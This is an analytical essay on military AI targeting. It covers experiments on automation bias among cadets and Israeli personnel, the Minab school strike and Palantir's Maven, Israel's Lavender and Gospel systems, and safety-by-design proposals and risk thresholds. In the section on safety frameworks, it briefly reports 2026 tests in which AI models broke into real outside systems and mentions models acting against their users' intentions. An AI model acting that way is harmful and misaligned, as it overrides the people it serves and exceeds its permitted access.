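Automation bias, the kind of failure seen with the Patriot, is the tendency to trust a machine's advice too much. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice despite evidence that it is reliable. Both are well known from civilian work, but until recently there was little experimental evidence on armed forces.

The largest experiment is now mainly of historical interest. Horowitz and Kahn asked about 9,000 adults in nine countries to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of the wings and tail. Participants practised five times, then judged ten partly hidden aircraft, with seven or ten seconds to look at each. After most answers, an adviser suggested an identification and the participant could change their answer. The adviser was either an AI or a human analyst, was either thoroughly tested or still in testing, and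 gave right or wrong suggestions at random.

People switched their answers 23 per cent of the time. With an AI adviser, the estimated rate was 20 per cent among those who knew least about AI, 25 per cent among those who knew a little more, and 16 per cent among those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a little knowledge making people overconfident. But the rates include changes from a wrong answer to a right one, so a switch isn't necessarily a mistake. Participants also averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of five when practising, barely better than chance, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice.

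In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared their results with those of 702 people from the earlier survey who were also 25 or younger and had been to university. In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to check the advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer from the AI in 3.9 per cent of trials and civilians in 9.0 per cent. About half of the advice was wrong, so cadets followed roughly 8 per cent of the wrong advice and civilians roughly 18 per cent.

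This is encouraging, but it probably overstates how good a safeguard the cadets were. The figure counts only people who changed their answer to match the AI's. It leaves out anyone who had already made the same mistake as the AI, although that error would also have gone uncaught. This matters in the warehouse example, where the analyst and the software may both mistake a flour merchant's lorries for army trucks.

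Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 per cent of trials and civilians in 45.1 per cent, and conclude that aversion is far more common than bias. This result is harder to accept because only about half of the advice was correct, so the figures would mean that people rejected about nine in ten correct recommendations. More likely, the count includes participants who already had the right answer and kept it. The researchers warn that they cannot tell distrust from confidence in one's first answer.

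It is also unclear whether military education made the difference. The cadets were already much better at the task, scoring 77 per cent in practice against 52, though the gap remained when the researchers allowed for this. They took the test three years later, when AI was more familiar. They are also still students, who have not yet had to approve decisions on duty when tired.

In a 2024 Australian experiment, described in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues gave 81 officer cadets control of a simulated remote gun. Each cadet watched twelve clips of about twenty seconds each, in which a stranger carrying either a weapon or a harmless object, such as a camera or a phone, approached friendly soldiers. The cadets were to shoot only if they positively identified hostile intent. Some clips had labels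 like those of recognition software, and some of the labels were wrong.

Correct or not, the labels made no statistically significant difference to the cadets' decisions. The cadets could have used the help, because in one series of clips they were much more likely to decide to shoot a stranger holding a camera than to hold fire on one holding a rifle. Dobos and colleagues had told them that the labels could be inaccurate, which may explain why the cadets ignored them. With only 81 participants, the experiment could also have missed a modest effect.

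The best evidence on military personnel comes from *Black Box Warfare* (2026), for which Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross rebuilt the interface of a real targeting system and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli personnel. The abstract, reprinted in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion", especially where a strike would cause high collateral damage. Shereshevsky's essay on the study, *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), says that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the system. More detailed information removed the difference, and the researchers found no automation bias.

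This is a serious challenge to critics who treat rubber-stamping as inevitable, and Shereshevsky is right that many of them assumed it without evidence. But the comparison concerns how willing people were to approve a strike, not whether they could identify the bad strikes. A reviewer who rejects a tenth of all recommendations at random is averse to algorithms but catches few errors. Shereshevsky stresses that this is a single study with clear limitations.

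Participants in an experiment also know that they are being watched, and they make only a handful of decisions, with no war going on. Critics worry about someone reviewing the two-hundredth file of a long night, from a system that has been right all week. Press accounts of approvals within twenty seconds in Gaza, which the Israeli army disputes, are closer to that situation. The experiments show that military personnel do not automatically defer to AI, but not whether months of routine use would change this.

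### When people are the weaker part

Defenders of military AI fairly reply that the human check deserves as much suspicion as the machine. The Vincennes crew would have done better to believe their instruments, and the Australian cadets shot at people carrying cameras. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, recalls a Ranger platoon twenty hours into a 27-hour firefight in Afghanistan in 2009, and the title describes the kind of error that exhausted soldiers make. Software does not get tired or frightened, and it could warn a crew that the aircraft they are about to shoot down is climbing. Despite that experience in Afghanistan, Ramos argues for human judgement.

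AI tools have produced some impressive results in planning. At DASH 3, a US Air Force exercise held in Las Vegas in September 2025, tools from half a dozen companies competed with American, Canadian and British personnel (Breaking Defense, 2026). The U.S. Air Force's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that people took about 19 minutes to produce courses of action, 48 per cent of which were viable. The software took less than a minute, and 97 per cent of the best tool's plans were viable.

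The Air Force compared the best of several tools with people in general, which favours the software, though hardly enough to explain a gap of 49 points. More importantly, both figures are for people and machines working separately. They don't measure how good the plans would be after an officer reviewed the software's output, or whether officers who produce viable plans half the time would find the three bad plans in every hundred from the software. The officers might, since spotting a flaw in a plan is often easier than writing a good one.

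Commanders cannot review everything the software produces. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* reports that in the previous exercise, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about one every 0.6 seconds. A commander can look at only the few that the software ranks highest, so the ranking becomes part of the decision. The software was about as accurate as people, and in one case a single adjustment would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 to over 90 per cent. Testers should find a fault that affects a fifth of the output, because an officer who sees three options at a time may never notice the pattern.

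Lushenko cites research from 2024 in which teams of a person and a machine did worse than the better of the two working alone. This can easily happen when the person overrules a usually correct machine at the wrong moments, or defers to it despite being the better judge. A team does better than either member alone only when the two make different mistakes and the team can tell which of them to believe.

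### Which remedies help

Governments mention training more than any other remedy, and the evidence for it is promising but indirect. The West Point cadets followed bad advice less often than the civilians. They also switched nearly twice as often for a thoroughly tested adviser as for one still in testing, while the civilians hardly distinguished between the two. However, the training was not randomly assigned. Horowitz and Kahn's curve also suggests that a short introduction could do harm if it makes people confident in AI without teaching them where AI fails.

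Senior officers seem to want safeguards. Lushenko's October 2023 survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges found that they trusted AI more when it was precise, served non-lethal purposes, left some control to people and came under international oversight. But they were giving opinions about hypothetical systems, and a sceptical officer may still approve a real system's recommendation when busy.

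Explanations on a display should be judged by what they make people do. In the Israeli experiments, details about the evidence removed the aversion, and the researchers say that they also led to more thoughtful evaluation. This clearly helps when the system is right, but a persuasive explanation of a wrong output could lead someone to approve a bad strike. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs make users engage critically with an output and verify it independently. Explanations that were too simple or too demanding could increase misplaced trust, especially among people who knew little about AI. For the warehouse, links to the raw video and to a source the model did not use would therefore be more useful than a paragraph explaining the model's confidence.

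Forced second looks are the least tested of the three. The Cove article proposes several for army units to try. A second officer would have to approve AI-recommended strikes above a set level of expected harm. The operator would read out the score, the model and the origin of the data, and the commander would acknowledge each. The legal adviser would ask whether the target is lawful on evidence that does not come from the AI. These checks are sensible and easy to adopt, but the article offers them only as examples and reports no results. A second officer adds little if both officers look at the same screen and the first has already approved the strike.

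Participants in the aircraft experiments were also forced to look for themselves, since they had to commit to an answer before they saw the advice. This may well protect against automation bias by giving people something to compare the advice with. Neither experiment included a group that saw the advice first, so they cannot show how much it helps. An armed force could run that comparison in an ordinary exercise.

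These measures will still be needed as software improves. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with aids that were always highly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. Airport security services address a similar problem by inserting images of fake weapons into X-ray scans, which keeps screeners alert and shows how many they miss. Targeting staff could do the same in exercises by adding files on known bakeries and flour stores to the target queue. The share that reviewers reject would directly measure how well they catch the machine's errors.

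## What do the Minab school strike and the Gaza targeting systems show?

US targeting records listed a primary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran, as a military facility, and nobody took it off the list. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, missiles that were almost certainly American killed more than 150 people at the school, most of them children.

The Pentagon has not published its inquiry into the strike. The fullest public account comes from Bloomberg, which described the findings in September 2026, citing anonymous officials involved in the inquiry. Readers cannot tell whether any of them had a reason to shift blame onto the software or away from it. A UN fact-finding mission on Iran also reported that month. According to UN Geneva's *HRC 63- Human Rights in Iran* (2026), the mission interviewed 73 witnesses and examined satellite images, video and 75 documents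 from Iran's government, but had no access to the country. Only part of that evidence concerns Minab, because the mission also investigated Iran's killing of protesters.

### A school on an old target list

The school stood on land that was once part of a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Erfan (2026) writes in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* that by 2017, walls and separate entrances appear to have cut the school off from the base. A satellite image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. Chennamkulath (2026) explains in *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* that US databases nevertheless continued to list the site as a Guard Corps facility.

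*Letter re Minab 7.13.26* (2026), from the office of Senator Adam Schiff, cites press reports that in 2019 an analyst noted the site's apparent change from naval facility to school. But the analyst entered the remark in a digital tool that was not connected to the authoritative database that staff use to develop targets. Reviewers looked at the site several more times in later years, and nobody corrected the database entry.

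The Decoder, citing the New York Times, reports the imagery behind the strike was seven years old. If so, it dates from about 2019 and should already have shown the playground, so its age alone would not explain the mistake. Perhaps nobody looked at the imagery closely, or staff trusted the label more than the image.

### From the database to the strike

Officers at US Central Command, which ran the campaign, used outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency to create the target coordinates. Middle East Eye (2026) attributes this to the New York Times, which cited people briefed on the investigation.

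EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) relays Bloomberg's report that Maven included the school among the sites it recommended for attack on the first day. "Recommended" could mean that the software picked the site out of thousands of records, or merely that it ranked a target that officers had already listed. The Decoder says that Claude, running inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets that day. US forces struck about the same number, so the figure may be a count of strikes rather than suggestions.

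By every available account, a person then approved the attack. Bloomberg describes Maven as informing a human decision, and the Pentagon says that commanders decide whether to strike. David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. His assessment does not address how carefully anyone reviewed the attack.

In *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence* (2026), a CNN story reprinted by Egypt Independent, sources say that senior commanders bypassed database warnings that intelligence on possible targets was severely out of date. Two of the sources said the commanders did this for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war. If the sources are right, the commanders had a reason to doubt the file before they approved it.

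Two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the school at about the same time as others struck naval targets nearby. Erfan suggests that the naval base was the intended target. According to Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, the UN mission concluded that US forces had aimed at the school building itself. Bloomberg's account that the building was on the target list supports the mission's conclusion, because it would explain the strike without a stray missile.

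The mission and Bloomberg differ on why the building was a target. According to Ynetnews' *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026), a Reuters report, the mission found that the United States had relied on intelligence placing a senior Iranian commander at the site. Bloomberg's sources describe an old label that nobody had corrected. Both may be right, because intelligence about a commander at "the Guard Corps compound" would have seemed more credible to someone whose database still showed a compound. But if that intelligence put the school on the target list, Maven's recommendation mattered less.

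### The dead, and the official response

The number of dead is still uncertain. In March, Michigan Public's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) reported that at least 165 civilians were killed, while Iranian officials quoted by The New York Times (2026) said at least 175. A UN communication in July cited information that at least 168 people had died. In September, the fact-finding mission put the number at 157, including 123 children. Airwars describes in *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike* (2026) how it spent months collecting the names and ages of the dead from public material. A list of names is the best way to settle the number, since anyone can check it for duplicates and mistakes.

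There is much less doubt about who fired. The New York Times noted that the United States is the only country in the war that uses Tomahawks, and a preliminary US assessment also pointed to US forces. Reuters (2026) reported that President Trump first blamed Iran without evidence, then said he would accept the result of the inquiry. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, later testified that the incident "correlated" with a US attack. The US military has still not officially accepted responsibility.

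Trump said in June that "nobody" had intentionally attacked a girls' school. That is compatible with the UN mission's finding that US forces were reckless, meaning that they aimed at the building while aware of a substantial risk that it was civilian. The mission called the failure to identify the school "beyond mere negligence". News reports disagree on which war crime the mission named. Anzalone and Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026) report an indiscriminate attack, whereas EconoTimes quotes the separate offence of attacking a civilian object.

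The mission's evidence about the cause is weaker. In the passage Anzalone quotes, the mission reports that "credible civil society organizations" considered verification failures, including outdated intelligence, the most likely explanation. This inference is reasonable, but it comes from outside the US targeting process.

The Pentagon's investigators reportedly submitted their findings in April. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) covered the July demand for their release, and CNN reported three days later that military leaders had held off on ordering a standard review of the intelligence. In October, Bloomberg's sources said that senior officials planned to wait until after the midterm elections. O'Connor reported that the findings were still unpublished on 26 November, more than three weeks after the vote.

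### Would the strike have happened anyway?

The officials Bloomberg cites named several failures, and AI was only one of them, though Erfan's headline says the Pentagon blamed AI. Asking whether the strike would have happened without each failure gives a rough idea of how much that failure mattered.

The uncorrected database entry is the strongest candidate for the cause of the Minab strike. If the entry had described the site as a school, the site would presumably have gone on the no-strike list, and Maven would not have recommended it as a military facility. Even if someone had reported a commander there, staff would have had to explain why they wanted to attack a protected building.

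Time pressure only partly explains the strike. The wrong entry went uncorrected for about seven years, mostly in peacetime, and through several reviews by people who were not trying to strike 1,000 targets in a day. More time on 28 February might have changed nothing if the reviewers had only reread the same entry. But according to CNN, haste contributed directly to the final approval. To heed the warnings, commanders would have needed to have the site looked at again, and even a quick look could have revealed the football pitch.

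The effect of the staff cuts is harder to judge. According to Erfan's summary, Bloomberg reported that the Pentagon had cut its civilian-harm staff by roughly 90 per cent. Central Command's team went from ten people to one, and no civilian-harm specialist examined the school before the strike. If the original ten had divided 1,000 targets equally and spent an hour on each, they would have needed 100 hours apiece, or two and a half working weeks, which is feasible for targets that planners had chosen well before the war. The one remaining person would have needed 25 weeks. But a full team might have concentrated on sites with known civilians nearby and accepted the school's military label. Bloomberg also blamed decisions about the team's role, so restoring the posts alone might not have been enough.

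If the CIA's account of the 1999 Chinese embassy bombing is right, people working without modern AI made much the same mistake as the one in Minab. American bombs hit the embassy in Belgrade that May, during NATO's air war over Kosovo, and killed three people. George Tenet, then CIA director, told Congress that officers had misidentified the building and that the databases meant to catch such errors did not show the embassy's correct location. China rejected the explanation.

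AI may still have contributed in two ways. According to Bloomberg's sources, it cut work on proposed target lists from hours to minutes, and without that speed a minor site might not have been among the first day's targets. Some Central Command staff also placed too much confidence in Maven's recommendations and reportedly expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, which it did not do. That would be automation bias, but this account is hard to reconcile with CNN's report that warnings existed, unless they were in the underlying databases and did not reach the people using Maven.

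Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. On the public record, the company has a fair point about the data, because Maven seems to have passed on a human error. But software can work as specified and still contribute to a bad decision if its users believe it checks things that it doesn't.

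### What Central Command changed

Central Command has responded by using AI for more of the checking. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), drawing on Bloomberg, reports dozens of changes to Maven by Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts decide whether a building is in military or civilian use. Staff also use more open-source material on civilian activity and have stricter procedures for updating planned targets before anyone authorises a strike.

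This is a sensible use of the technology. Software can compare every entry on a target list with recent images, which no team of ten could do in a day, and a recognition model can find features such as playground markings. Some staff had wrongly assumed they already had this check.

Maven's weak point is that it cannot correct the authoritative databases. If it flags a school and an analyst removes the site from one day's list, the wrong label will remain until somebody changes the record, much as it did after the analyst's note in 2019. Some defence officials and outside experts still worry that such errors could recur. Staff may also come to treat the absence of a flag as proof that a site is military. To know whether the new checks are reliable enough for that, Central Command would have to measure how many known civilian buildings the checks miss, and it has published no such figure.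 A flag is also useful only if commanders act on it, and according to CNN they did not do so in February.

### Lavender and Gospel

The Israeli military also used Maven in the war with Iran, according to five people cited in a Washington Post report that The Inquirer (2026) carried. Two of its own systems, Gospel and Lavender, had earlier drawn wide attention to AI targeting. It used them in Gaza after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. Gospel recommends buildings and other structures as targets. According to people who used it, Lavender identifies individuals.

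Most of what is public about Lavender comes from Yuval Abraham, an Israeli journalist who interviewed six intelligence officers for a report published in April 2024 by +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner, Local Call. The officers said that Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for the likelihood that they belonged to the armed wing of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. The model learned the characteristics of known members from surveillance data and then searched for people with similar characteristics. Commanders set the minimum score for treating someone as a target and changed it during the war. At one point the system had marked as many as 37,000 people.

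Before the army approved wide use of the lists, staff checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and found that about 90 per cent belonged to the armed groups. If that share held for all 37,000, about 3,700 people were on the list by mistake. If the sample was 300 names, sampling error alone means the true share of mistakes could plausibly lie between about 7 and 13 per cent, or roughly 2,400 to 5,000 people.

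The rate could also have changed after the check. Lowering the threshold adds people who resemble known militants less closely, so precision would normally fall. The officers said Lavender sometimes marked police and civil defence workers, militants' relatives, people who shared a militant's name, and residents using a phone that had once belonged to a militant. One source said the training data had included civil defence workers. If so, the system had partly learned the wrong category. The check also did not establish that each correctly identified member was a lawful target at the time of an attack.

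One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man. At that speed, one reviewer could check all 37,000 names in under nine days of continuous work. This would catch a woman listed by mistake, but not a male civil defence worker. The sources also said that in the first weeks the army accepted the deaths of 15 or 20 civilians in a strike on a junior militant, and that it often attacked such men at home. People set those limits, and a more accurate model would not have changed them.

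Less is public about Gospel. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of Israel's general staff, said in 2023 that the military had once produced about 50 targets a year in Gaza. During the 2021 war, he said, a machine produced 100 a day, and the military attacked half of them. In an earlier report, from November 2023, Abraham quoted a former intelligence officer who called the operation around Gospel a "mass assassination factory". Neither account describes how the system scores a building, and the Israeli military has not published an error rate for it.

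The Israeli military rejected the main claims. In April 2024 it said it used no AI system to identify terrorists or predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people approved for attack, and said analysts had to examine each target independently under its rules and international law.

The first part of that denial is hard to reconcile with a February 2023 talk by the head of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency. The Guardian reported that the officer described how the unit had used machine learning in 2021 to find unknown members of a militant group from known ones. The officer also said that people made the decisions, which fits the second part of the denial. The talk is evidence that Israel had such a tool before the war, but it doesn't show whether analysts later skipped their checks.

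Later reporting supported some of this account. In December 2024, the New York Times found that an order issued on 7 October 2023 let officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in a strike, close to the limit Abraham's sources had described. The military acknowledged that its rules had changed but said it had followed the law. In August 2025, the Guardian, +972 and Local Call reported that a classified Israeli database listed about 8,900 militants as dead or probably dead by May of that year. Gaza's health ministry counted 53,000 dead at the time, so named militants made up about 17 per cent of the dead. The military called the figures incorrect.

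That percentage does not measure Lavender's error rate, because many of the dead were bystanders in strikes on correctly identified people or died in attacks that didn't involve the system. The database would also miss fighters nobody had identified. The evidence on human review of targets conflicts. The officers Abraham interviewed described near-automatic approval, but the experiments in *Black Box Warfare* found Israeli personnel wary of the machine.

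### What only the logs can settle

In Minab, people had created the wrong label years earlier, and the software appears to have kept it. An army can fix that kind of error by correcting the record. In Gaza, if Abraham's sources are right, a model produced the labels, and its users knew that about one in ten was wrong. An army that uses such a model has to decide how many mistaken deaths it will accept, because any model that infers membership from behaviour will make some errors.

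The cases show that a person's approval does not guarantee that anyone has checked a target against independent evidence. A human decision preceded the Minab strike, and the school was still hit. The cases also weaken the claim that faster targeting automatically protects civilians.

Neither case shows that AI-assisted targeting is more dangerous to civilians than older methods. Showing that would require error rates from comparable campaigns with and without the software, and older methods also produced errors, as in the Belgrade bombing. Minab is also a single strike that became famous because it went so badly wrong. We cannot tell from it how many other old entries Maven passed on, or how many mistakes Maven helped staff to catch.

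For Minab, the most useful evidence would be Maven's record of the target. It could show whether the software proposed the school or officers imported it from an existing list. It could also show what label, image date and warnings appeared, who opened the file, and for how long. Together with the approval messages, it should reveal whether the reported intelligence about a commander contributed to the decision. For Lavender, investigators would need each person's score on the day of the strike, the threshold in force, the time an officer spent on the file, and how often officers refused approval. They would also have to identify the dead, because targeting logs do not record who was killed.

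## Can military AI be made safe by design?

After the Minab strike, US Central Command added checks to software that was already in use. Supporters of safety by design want developers to build in such limits from the start, so that a system cannot do the worst things even when its users make mistakes. The *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025), from a US National Science Foundation meeting of researchers, calls for safety to be a "first-class design objective".

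### The ethical governor

The best-known proposal of this kind comes from the American roboticist Ronald Arkin, who argued that armed robots could behave more ethically in battle than human soldiers. His "ethical governor" is named after the device that stops a steam engine from running too fast. In 2009 his team at the Georgia Institute of Technology demonstrated a prototype in simulation, with funding from the US Army.

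The governor sits between the program that proposes an attack and the weapon that carries it out. It works in four steps:

1. It turns sensor readings and mission data into statements, such as "the target is near a hospital".
2. It compares these statements with a list of prohibitions from the law of war and the rules of engagement. A single match blocks the attack.
3. It looks for an order to attack this kind of target. If there is none, the weapon does not fire.
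4. It searches for a weapon and a release point that keep the expected harm within a limit. A table sets the limit, from no collateral damage for the least important targets to a high level for the most important.

In one simulated mission, a drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral, and the governor blocked the attack because the cemetery counted as a cultural site. In another, an enemy convoy stood between a hospital and a block of flats, with a taxi nearby. The governor allowed the attack after finding a release point for a 500-pound bomb that would spare both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi.

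The program tested the most effective weapon first and moved to a smaller one only if the harm exceeded the table's limit. In the team's invented example, the bomb could hurt civilians up to 2,000 feet away and a small missile only up to 20 feet, though the missile was much less likely to destroy the convoy. Because the bomb passed, the program did not test the missile, which a legal adviser checking precautions would have asked about.

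Arkin's team openly assumed that machines would one day be able to tell combatants from civilians and estimate the certainty of each identification. Without that ability, the governor applies its rules, however good, to unreliable information. If the database lists a school as a military site, as it did in Minab, the governor finds no matching prohibition and the attack goes ahead. Arkin told the technology journalist Hyman that the team had received "little or no feedback" from the Pentagon and did not know whether the Pentagon would use the design.

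### Simpler limits

Other built-in limits need much less reasoning from the machine.

| Limit | How it works | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Geofence | The weapon compares its position with a boundary and does not attack outside it | Correct position data, which an enemy can jam or fake |
| Target list | The weapon attacks only objects that match a stored description, such as a type of radar | A description that no civilian object fits |
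| Certainty threshold | The weapon holds fire if its confidence score is too low | Scores that reflect how often the model is right |
| Abort function | An operator or a fault detector cancels the attack | A working radio link, or a fault that software can detect, and enough time |

Engineers can check a geofence without understanding the drone's recognition model. They can show that the drone will not release a weapon outside a set area on the map, whatever the model's output. But an area around a warehouse that is large enough to cover moving trucks will probably also include civilian buildings, such as a bakery across the road.

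Designers must also decide what the machine does when it reaches a limit. A factory robot can stop. *White paper* (2026), on the transfer of civilian research to defence, points out that inaction can itself be a mission failure, so a military system may have to carry on in a degraded state. Carrying on is reasonable for a gun defending a ship against a missile, but a drone hunting for trucks should usually call off the attack, because missing a truck does less harm than bombing the wrong vehicle.

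### Responsibility across the life cycle

A broader version of the claim covers everyone who plans, builds, buys and uses a system. Its fullest statement is *Responsible by Design* (2025), by the Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (GC REAIM), which the Dutch government launched in 2023. The commission's members include Jeroen van den Hoven, who helped devise the tracking and tracing conditions for human control. The commission wants legal and ethical compliance to begin with the first plans, because the people who eventually use a system may be unable to fix its flaws.

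It therefore asks developers to identify the relevant law before they design anything, and asks armed forces to write down who is responsible for what at each stage. They should record training data, model settings, outputs and human interventions, and report malfunctions. They should test AI as thoroughly as other safety-critical equipment, and test it again after significant updates.

GC REAIM also describes several design techniques. "Enveloping" confines a system to moral limits that people set in advance, much as Arkin's prohibitions do. "Defeaters" are signals that give an operator reason to doubt the output, such as a note that the image of the warehouse is seven years old. A system can also flag a "hard choice", where no option is clearly better, and leave it to a person. Another approach divides the work so that people set the goals and make the morally significant decisions.

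The commission gives no trial results for these techniques, and some look more promising than others. Software can easily detect an old image. Flagging a hard choice is more difficult, because the system must first classify the choice as hard. If it has misidentified the flour merchant's lorries as army trucks, it will classify the choice as easy and flag nothing.

### What companies claim

Arms companies often present their products as already precise. Wood and colleagues cite a South Korean anti-tank missile, the Cheongeom, which can lock on to fixed targets without its operator in an emergency. According to the publicity, its algorithm was trained on more than 800,000 image frames. The Ukrainian company TAF Drones says its guidance module "enables precise targeting even if communication is lost". The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the technology industry, reports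 that Israeli start-ups are marketing AI weapons abroad as "battle-tested" and more precise.

Wood and colleagues calculate that 800,000 frames would make less than ten hours of film. This comparison is a little unfair, since well-chosen still images can show far more variety than continuous film. But the number of images does not measure how often the missile picks the wrong vehicle, and neither does the label "battle-tested", which shows only that someone has used the weapon in battle.

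"Precision" can also mean either hitting the point one aimed at or aiming at the right thing. If the UN mission is correct that US forces aimed at the school in Minab, the missiles were precise in the first sense. GC REAIM finds "little empirical evidence" that using AI to identify targets reduces civilian harm.

### How safe is safe enough?

None of these proposals includes a figure for how often a system may fail. A risk threshold supplies that figure by setting the level of risk above which someone must act to reduce it. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) distinguishes this threshold from risk tolerance, which is the amount of risk a society is willing to bear. Tolerance is set first, and the threshold then turns it into something engineers can check.

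Both researchers work at the AI Now Institute, and they take this distinction from Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the first atomic bombs and later on nuclear power. Starr argued that in a democracy, experts measure a risk, and the public and its representatives decide whether to accept it. He suggested that nuclear power should cause at most 100 deaths a year per million people, about the level of risk people accept in everyday life.

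Civil aviation has the clearest threshold. The US aviation regulator, the FAA, requires catastrophic failures of aircraft systems to be "extremely improbable". *14 C.F.R. § 25.4* (2024) defines this as not expected during the total operational life of all aeroplanes of a type. Engineers take this to mean less than once in a billion flight hours. According to the FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B*, they estimate the rate by dividing the number of failures they predict over the life of all aeroplanes of the type by the total hours flown.

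The figure goes back to accident records. Aircraft had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and system faults caused about a tenth of these. Regulators assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic system failures and shared the risk among them:

1/1,000,000 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000,000

No manufacturer can prove by flying that a system fails no more than once in a billion hours. Reaching 95 per cent confidence would take about three billion hours without a failure, or more than 340 years for 1,000 aircraft flying day and night. Engineers rely on design instead. If two independent parts each fail once in 100,000 hours, the chance of both failing in a given hour is one in ten billion. The FAA counts several failures as one if engineers cannot show that they are independent. For software, engineers follow a development process that becomes stricter as the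 possible harm increases, rather than calculating a failure rate.

Aviation is a success for safety by design, but its methods are hard to apply to learned models. For example, two recognition models trained on similar images may make the same mistakes, in which case the second adds little protection. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) reports that standard aviation methods have so far worked for machine learning only up to level C, the middle of five levels. The top level is for functions whose failure could destroy the aircraft.

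Targeting software has no comparable public threshold. Khlaaf and Myers West use safety integrity levels, a scale from industrial engineering, to illustrate possible thresholds. The last two columns show the results of applying each level's most lenient limit to the trial calculation and to the 13,000 targets of the Iran campaign.

| Level | Permitted failures | Failure-free trials for 95 per cent confidence | Wrong targets in 13,000 |
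|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 uses | 29 | 1,300 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 299 | 130 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 2,995 | 13 |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 29,956 | About 1 |

The comparison is loose because engineers made this scale for safety equipment such as emergency shut-offs, but it shows what a government would have to decide. Thirty successful trials are easy to arrange, but they would not rule out 1,300 wrong targets.

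Military standards are less exact than Khlaaf and Myers West imply. The Pentagon's safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, rates each hazard by its severity and probability. In a matrix published by NDIA, a US defence industry association, a catastrophic hazard with a "remote" probability counts as a "serious" risk. According to another NDIA presentation, the standard does not make numerical assessments mandatory, so AI developers are not abandoning a precise numerical standard. But even a scale in words requires someone to name the hazard and judge how likely it is, which a general promise of safety does not.

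### Can a component be safe?

One objection is that no component is safe in itself, because safety means freedom from unacceptable harm, and harm depends on the software, weapon, users, surroundings and enemy together. A geofenced weapon that endangers nobody in the open sea may kill dozens in a market. Khlaaf and Myers West compare this to aviation, where regulators approve a particular aircraft design against specific requirements and never certify "vehicles" in general.

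The argument is sound, but engineers can still prove that a component has a specific property, such as never releasing a weapon outside a boundary. That proof can then serve as evidence in an assurance case for a particular use. The argument does rule out selling a model or a guidance module as "safe" without specifying the use.

### Borrowed words

Khlaaf and Myers West mainly object to what they call "safety revisionism". In engineering, they say, a safety case is an assurance case for one specific application, in which safety is judged against an externally set threshold. AI companies use the same term without a defined application or an agreed threshold. Military officials know the older meaning, so they may wrongly believe that a model has passed that kind of scrutiny.

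Google DeepMind's safety framework uses a safety case to help set a target, although a safety case should show that a system has met one. AI developers also promise that a model will not "cause large-scale catastrophe" without saying what would count as one or how unlikely it must be. The meaning of "red-teaming" has changed too. In computer security, it means a staged attack that tests whether an organisation can detect and respond to a real one. AI developers use it for attempts to draw harmful output from a model, after which they adjust its safeguards. Neither these attempts nor the adjustments show that the model meets a military requirement.

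This is a strong argument against accepting a developer's general safety report as evidence for a targeting system. Khlaaf and Myers West are less convincing when they dismiss the developers' concerns as speculative. Companies wrote these frameworks partly to address hazards that older methods hardly covered, such as a model acting against its users' intentions. The 2026 cyber tests, in which models broke into real outside systems, make those hazards harder to dismiss. A military buyer needs separate evidence on each kind of hazard.

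### Models without a defined use

Testable requirements come from a system's intended use, but developers build general-purpose models without a specific use in mind. Khlaaf and Myers West conclude that testers therefore have no requirements to verify such a model against, and that good results on puzzles or general tasks do not make up for this.

An army can supply many of the missing testable requirements itself by defining what an AI tool is for. For example, "a tool that summarises reports about a warehouse and cites a document for every claim" contains requirements the army can test, unlike "a military language model". The army would have to repeat the tests whenever the supplier changes the model, and stop staff from using the tool for other work.

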